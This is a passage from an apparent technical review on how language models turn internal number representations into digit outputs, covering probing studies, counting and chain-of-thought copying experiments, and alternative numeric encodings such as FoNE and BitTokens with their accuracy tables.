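|---|---|---|---|
| N = 700, B = 16, D = 1 | 43 | 11 | original answer in 100% |
| N = 453, B = 20, D = 1 | 22 | 02 | original answer in 100% |
| N = 453, B = 16, D = 0 | 453 | 05 | donor's answer in 99.84% |

If the output used the quotient from this token, replacing 28 with 43 should have changed the answer from 12 to 11, but the answer stayed the same. The only information the output positions use from this token is which digit the prompt asks for.

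The networks read D early. Blocking attention to its token in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, but blocking it in layers 1 to 9 reduced accuracy to 35%. A search for the connections that matter found that N, B and D reach the output positions by mostly separate routes. The networks combine them there, possibly by computing a quotient, but Darade and Thorat did not analyse how.

The experiment used small networks trained on one task, and the unused quotient was at an earlier token, so it does not prove that language models ignore what probes find. Sun and colleagues probed the position where the model predicts its answer, so the information they found was at least in the right place. But the risk is the same. If one of the small networks had made an error, a probe at the token for D might have found the correct quotient, and it would have been easy to conclude that the network had lost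 the right number before writing its answer. Dalton found a similar gap in a full language model, whose carries were easy to probe but hard to control.

### Changing the output in counting tasks

Two studies of counting come closer to testing the readout. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, asked Qwen3-8B questions such as how many cats a passage mentions. Among the tokens 1 to 9, the correct one scored highest in only 13.7% of cases, but rounding the output of a linear probe gave the correct count in 98.7%. The probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the digits' rows in the unembedding, and Garcia attributes the errors to this.

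Retraining only those nine rows raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7%. This is nearly the same as training a probe, because choosing the largest w_t · h among only nine tokens with newly trained rows amounts to applying a linear classifier to the final state. The result shows that the last layer still has information about the count, which a probe at an early layer can't show. It doesn't show that the original model had prepared the count for output and then failed to read it.

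When the modified model generated text freely from its whole vocabulary, it got 0% right because other tokens outscored the digits. Changing some of the attention weights instead gave 83.1% accuracy, compared with 7.2% for the original model. Garcia concludes that part of the problem arises before the output layer. The perpendicular directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because Gemma 4 12B holds a number in such directions and still prints it correctly one step later.

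Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, gave small models the word "apple" ten times and asked for the count. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8. According to the logit lens, the model's leading number was 12 before the MLP in layer 14 and 8 after it. Setting this MLP's output to zero changed the wrong answer, so the MLP helps cause it.

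Venkatesh describes this as overwriting a correct count, because a linear probe could recover the count at every layer after the embedding. But the leading number was already wrong before the MLP. The probe is also weak evidence, because its 13 prompts differed only in how often the word appeared. Repeating the word more often made the prompt longer, so the probe may have detected length instead of the count.

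### Answers copied from the written working

These difficulties concern models that answer at once, but when a model writes out its working first, the final answer often involves no new calculation. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B on 500 school mathematics word problems from GSM8K. The final answer matched the last number in the working in 96% to 97% of cases. Even when the final answer was wrong, the two matched in 90.5% to 95.7% of cases.

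Such a match could also occur if the model calculated the answer twice. To rule this out, Liu took working that led to the right answer, added a sentence giving a wrong one, and had the model write only the final answer. If the working ended in 72, for example, the added sentence might say that the answer is 73. Qwen and Llama copied the wrong number in 87% to 95% of cases. When Liu added the wrong number without a sentence around it, Qwen copied it in only 45% of cases and Llama in 26%. Gemma copied the wrong number in only 12% to 19% of cases, although Liu could test it only on a subset of problems.

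Qwen could sometimes complete the last step of a calculation itself, but rarely did so when there was a number to copy. When Liu replaced the right answer in the working with a wrong one, Qwen answered correctly in 7.6% of cases. When Liu instead cut the working off before the answer first appeared, Qwen answered correctly in 39.9%.

Larger models were more selective about which numbers they copied. Qwen2.5-7B copied a wrong number in 9.5% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 4.5% to 31.7%, depending on the number. Both still relied heavily on finding the right answer in the text.

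Answers of this kind reveal little about conversion, because the number is already in the text as tokens and the model has to find it and repeat it. If the model turned an internal result into digits, it did so earlier, when it first wrote the number in its working. A wrong final answer is then usually a copy of an earlier mistake, and a probe just before the final answer would mostly detect the number about to be copied. Studying conversion in written solutions requires looking at the individual steps, as Sun and colleagues did. Liu's experiments do not show how the models calculated those steps.

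### Which errors arise at readout?

An intervention is evidence that a model loses accuracy when turning its hidden state into digits only if it makes the model print a better number that the model already held. By this standard, none of the five studies that report a better number inside the model shows such a loss.

| Study | What the researchers changed | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
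| Sun and colleagues | the prompt, by asking again | information about the correct digit is present |
| Štefánik and colleagues | hidden states, using the correct answer | later layers can use a number supplied to them |
| Yuchi and colleagues | the model's weights, by fine-tuning | information about the comparison is present, and training can improve the stated answer |
| Darade and Thorat | what the output reads from one token | a decodable quotient can have no effect on the answer |
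| Garcia | digit rows or attention weights, by training | the final state contains information that the original digit rows do not select |
| Venkatesh | one late MLP, by removing it | a late layer contributes to a wrong count |

Garcia's result comes closest to showing that a model loses a correct number when it writes the answer, but it concerns counting and depends on newly trained weights. Feucht and colleagues' experiment on the month questions Llama-3.1-8B got wrong is still better evidence. The model itself often printed the correct sum from a copied internal result, without a probe to find the number or a person to supply it. The same method would work for ordinary sums if one could find two prompts that share an internal result but differ in how reliably the model prints it.

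## Models given a numeric output in place of digit tokens

If writing numbers as digit tokens makes a model less accurate, a model that outputs numbers in another form should calculate better. Several teams have built models that read each number as one special token, whose vector is computed from the number's value. These models also output a complete number in one step. They often do much better than models with ordinary tokens, but the two kinds of model differ in more than their output.

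### FoNE: digits read from angles

In *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the team that found waves in GPT-2 XL built similar waves into small transformers by hand. FoNE, short for Fourier Number Embedding, gives a whole number x one pair of coordinates per digit:

[cos(2πx/10), sin(2πx/10), cos(2πx/100), sin(2πx/100), cos(2πx/1000), …]

Digits after the decimal point get pairs with shorter periods. Zeros fill the rest of the vector.

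At the output, the model's final state contains a pair (p, q) for each digit. The digit is the j from 0 to 9 with the highest score

p·cos(2πj/10) + q·sin(2πj/10).

This is a small unembedding with ten fixed rows, used again for every decimal place. Suppose the answer is 52 and the model outputs the pair (0.31, 0.95) for the units and (−1, 0) for the tens. The scores are then:

| Candidate digit | Angle | Units score | Tens score |
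|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36° | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| 2 | 72° | **1.00** | −0.31 |
| 3 | 108° | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 144° | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 180° | −0.31 | **1.00** |
| 6 | 216° | −0.81 | 0.81 |

An angle can be off by almost 18° before the digit changes, and this is true of every place, however long the number is.

The rule does only the last part of the conversion. If the model output the input code for 52, the units and tens would come out right, but the hundreds pair would be at 18.7°. That is slightly closer to 1 (36°) than to 0 (0°), so the rule would give 152. The network therefore still has to turn angles that move smoothly into angles that jump from digit to digit.

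Zhou and colleagues trained transformers from scratch with different number formats. One format, xVal, represents each number with a single token. It multiplies one learned vector by the number's value and produces its answer as a single number instead of digit tokens.

| Format | Tokens for the longest number in decimal addition | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
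| FoNE | 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 7 | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Subword tokens | 3 | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 1 | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

FoNE also reached 100% on three-digit multiplication in other runs. It needed 6,400 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on six-digit decimal addition, while the two ordinary formats needed 409,600, 64 times as many. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in the published version that a 38-million-parameter model with FoNE outperformed a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication.

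Digit tokens evidently don't limit accuracy much on addition, since the model that uses them gets 99.85% right. FoNE's main advantage there is that it needs less training data. xVal's failure shows that replacing digit tokens with a single numeric output is not enough by itself.

When Zhou and colleagues based FoNE's periods on 5 instead of 10, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 1.52%, because the model could not distinguish a 2 from a 7. Adding periods based on 2 and 5 to those based on 10 brought no clear gain, although pretrained models develop all three without being designed to. The researchers also tried storing each digit as a plain number, so that 567 became [5, 6, 7]. The best model with this code reached 99.3% on six-digit decimal addition after 100 passes through the training data, and FoNE did better after six passes. One problem is that the network rescales its vectors, which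 makes the plain codes for 888888 and 999999 almost identical.

### BitTokens: a number as 64 bits

Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, replaced the decimal circles with bits. Their format, BitTokens, which they first released in October 2025, uses the standard way in which computers store real numbers:

value = (−1)^sign × significand × 2^(exponent − 1023).

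For 52, which is 1.625 × 2⁵, the 64 bits are:

| Part | Number of bits | Bits for 52 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 0 | positive |
| Exponent | 11 | 10000000100 | 1028, or 5 + 1023 |
| Significand | 52 | 101000…0 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/8 = 1.625 |

The model receives these bits as values of −1 and 1, together with the bits of the number's reciprocal (here, 1/52). To output a number, it first predicts a special number token from its vocabulary. A separate output layer then uses the same hidden state to compute the probability that each bit is 1, and every bit with a probability above 0.5 becomes a 1. Ordinary software can convert the result to decimal, so the network never has to produce decimal digits.

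Kreitner and colleagues trained models with 117 million parameters on text and several numerical tasks at once. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from about 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The table shows how often the answer was exactly right.

| Format | Addition and subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword tokens | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| One token per digit | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
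| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

The models with BitTokens also learned to compare and sort numbers almost perfectly. FoNE did much worse than in its developers' tests, which used shorter numbers and models trained on one task at a time.

Kreitner and colleagues attribute FoNE's weakness in multiplication to the calculation rather than the output. A network can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle separately, as in the Clock algorithm, but the tens digit of a product depends on both the units and the tens of the operands. They argue that to multiply, the network has to recover the digits from the angles, multiply them, carry, and convert the result back into angles. An encoding in bits gives the network the binary digits from the start.

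### Where the gain from BitTokens comes from

Digit tokens do not seem to be a general bottleneck for arithmetic, since they did not hold back addition. When Kreitner and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, the score for addition was 1.000 with digit tokens and 0.998 with BitTokens. The score is roughly the share of the 15 significant digits that are right before the first error. BitTokens had a clear advantage only in division (0.995 against 0.773) and a small one in multiplication (0.985 against 0.964).

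The advantage in division depends on the reciprocal, which software outside the network computes. Without the reciprocal, the score fell from 0.995 to 0.351. Dividing by 52 is the same as multiplying by 1/52, so a network given 1/52 only has to multiply.

Other variations, again with several tasks trained together, show how much depends on the code and the training:

| Version | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
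|---|---|---|---|
| BitTokens, linear output layer | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.981 |
| BitTokens, bits taken directly from the final state | 0.985 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| BitTokens, two-layer output network | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| Base 10 instead of base 2 | 0.937 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| BitTokens, no curriculum | 0.948 | 0.385 | 0.376 |
| Digit tokens, with curriculum | 0.974 | 0.893 | 0.681 |
| Digit tokens, no curriculum | 0.967 | 0.484 | 0.560 |

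Without a curriculum, which starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones, digit tokens did better than BitTokens on all three operations. The choice of output layer made almost no difference. This is the only change in the table that affects the output alone, but it compares only different ways of reading bits, so it can't show how bits compare with digit tokens.

Writing digits one at a time can help a model calculate. For the mean of a short list, models trained on that task alone scored 0.965 with digit tokens and 0.534 with BitTokens. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that extra computation explains the gap. A model with L layers can use L × T layers of computation to write T digits, but only L layers to write a BitToken. The model can also use the digits already written as a record of its work. It could estimate the mean roughly, write the first digit, and then work on what remains.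 No format did well on exponentiation, where digit tokens scored 0.450 and BitTokens 0.391, or on standard deviations, where they scored 0.420 and 0.354.

### A decoder that starts with the units

Another design, the column-state decoder, outputs digits from right to left, as in addition on paper. In October 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* tested one on addition. For 372+158=, the language model receives one vector per operand, built from periodic features, the logarithm of the operand's size and its sign. A separate decoder takes the model's state at the answer position and outputs 0, then 3, then 5, which gives 530.

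The decoder also receives the operands' digits, already sorted into columns: (2, 7, 3) and (8, 5, 1). So in principle, it could add the columns itself and make little use of the language model. The researchers trained both parts together.

For larger models, they used a lighter method that keeps the ordinary text output. It adds a number vector to the usual token embeddings and trains the hidden states to encode properties such as digits, carries and the length of the answer. In another test, they left the numbers as text and used Abacus, a method that gives the model the column each digit belongs to. The table compares exact accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning with accuracy after each change.

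| Model and change | Longest operands in training | Within that range | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, column decoder | 6 digits | 30.2% → 99.5% | 0% → 58.3% | 0% → 1.4% |
| OPT-125M, column decoder | 6 digits | 36.4% → 100% | 0% → 59.0% | 0% → 1.5% |
| SmolLM-135M, column decoder | 6 digits | 94.7% → 99.3% | 15.9% → 59.3% | 0% → 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, number vectors, text output | 15 digits | 94.4% → 97.7% | 0.1% → 26.7% | 0% → 0.1% |
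| Qwen3-0.6B, number vectors, text output | 20 digits | 76.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 73.4% | 0% → 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Abacus, text output | 20 digits | 76.1% → 91.8% | 0% → 72.9% | 0% → 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B, number vectors, text output | 30 digits | 98.6% → 99.1% | 13.6% → 33.6% | 2.3% → 8.2% |

The column decoder helps a lot within the training range and somewhat beyond it. But with the decoder, the three small models have almost identical accuracy on longer numbers, although they differed widely without it. This suggests that the decoder and its sorted columns account for most of the accuracy. The results for Qwen3-0.6B also show that large gains are possible without changing the output. The best result on the longest numbers comes from including each digit's column in the model's input.

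### Better access to the sum, but no general rule

The researchers also trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-1B to see what the number vectors and extra training had changed. At the answer position, the probes' accuracy rose from 12.7% to 84.8% for the sum's last digit and from 62.5% to 100% for whether the sum was odd or even. Yet the model still solved only 0.1% of problems with operands three or four digits longer than in training. The researchers conclude that better internal access to numbers is not enough for a model to learn a rule that works on longer numbers.

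That conclusion is sound, but it does not show that the failure occurs at the output. The probes used operands below 1,000, while the model failed on operands of 18 and 19 digits, and nobody checked how it represented those numbers internally. Even for the small numbers, the probes identified the last two digits together in only 9.6% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that longer numbers test the model's ability to represent the number and its ability to apply the procedure at the same time. The column decoder has the same problem, since it uses a learned vector for each column position and some positions in longer numbers never occurred in training.

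### Changing only the output

Dutulescu and colleagues, by contrast, keep ordinary digit tokens and add a special token before each number. This token carries a vector computed from the number's value. When the model writes a number, it doesn't yet have the value, so it computes a substitute vector from its hidden state and then writes the digits with that vector as an added input. This design outperformed standard models on arithmetic. Because the model still writes digit tokens, the gain can't come from dropping them, although the extra vector may make them easier to write.

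However, even when training pushed the substitute vector towards the true one, the remaining difference could make the written numbers worse. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore also trained the model to write digits from its own imperfect vectors. This suggests that an approximately correct internal number may not be enough unless the later steps have been trained to handle its errors.

To isolate the effect of the output format, one could train four models, one for each combination of input and output format, using digit tokens or number vectors for each. All four would need the same data, curriculum and number of layers. One could then compare models with the same input format. Baeumel and colleagues used this design for their small transformers, but with whole-number tokens instead of number vectors.

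The comparison would also have to control for the extra computation involved in writing several tokens. One could have the digit model predict all its digits at once, or let the number-vector model compute over the same number of blank tokens before it answers.

Even then, a numeric output could improve the calculation itself, because training on it also changes the earlier layers. To separate this effect from the effect on conversion, a second experiment could freeze a trained model up to a middle layer and train two copies of the remaining layers on the same problems, one to write digit tokens and the other to output a number vector. Both copies would receive the same internal states, so if the number-vector copy were consistently more accurate with equal computation, writing digit tokens would be the harder conversion.
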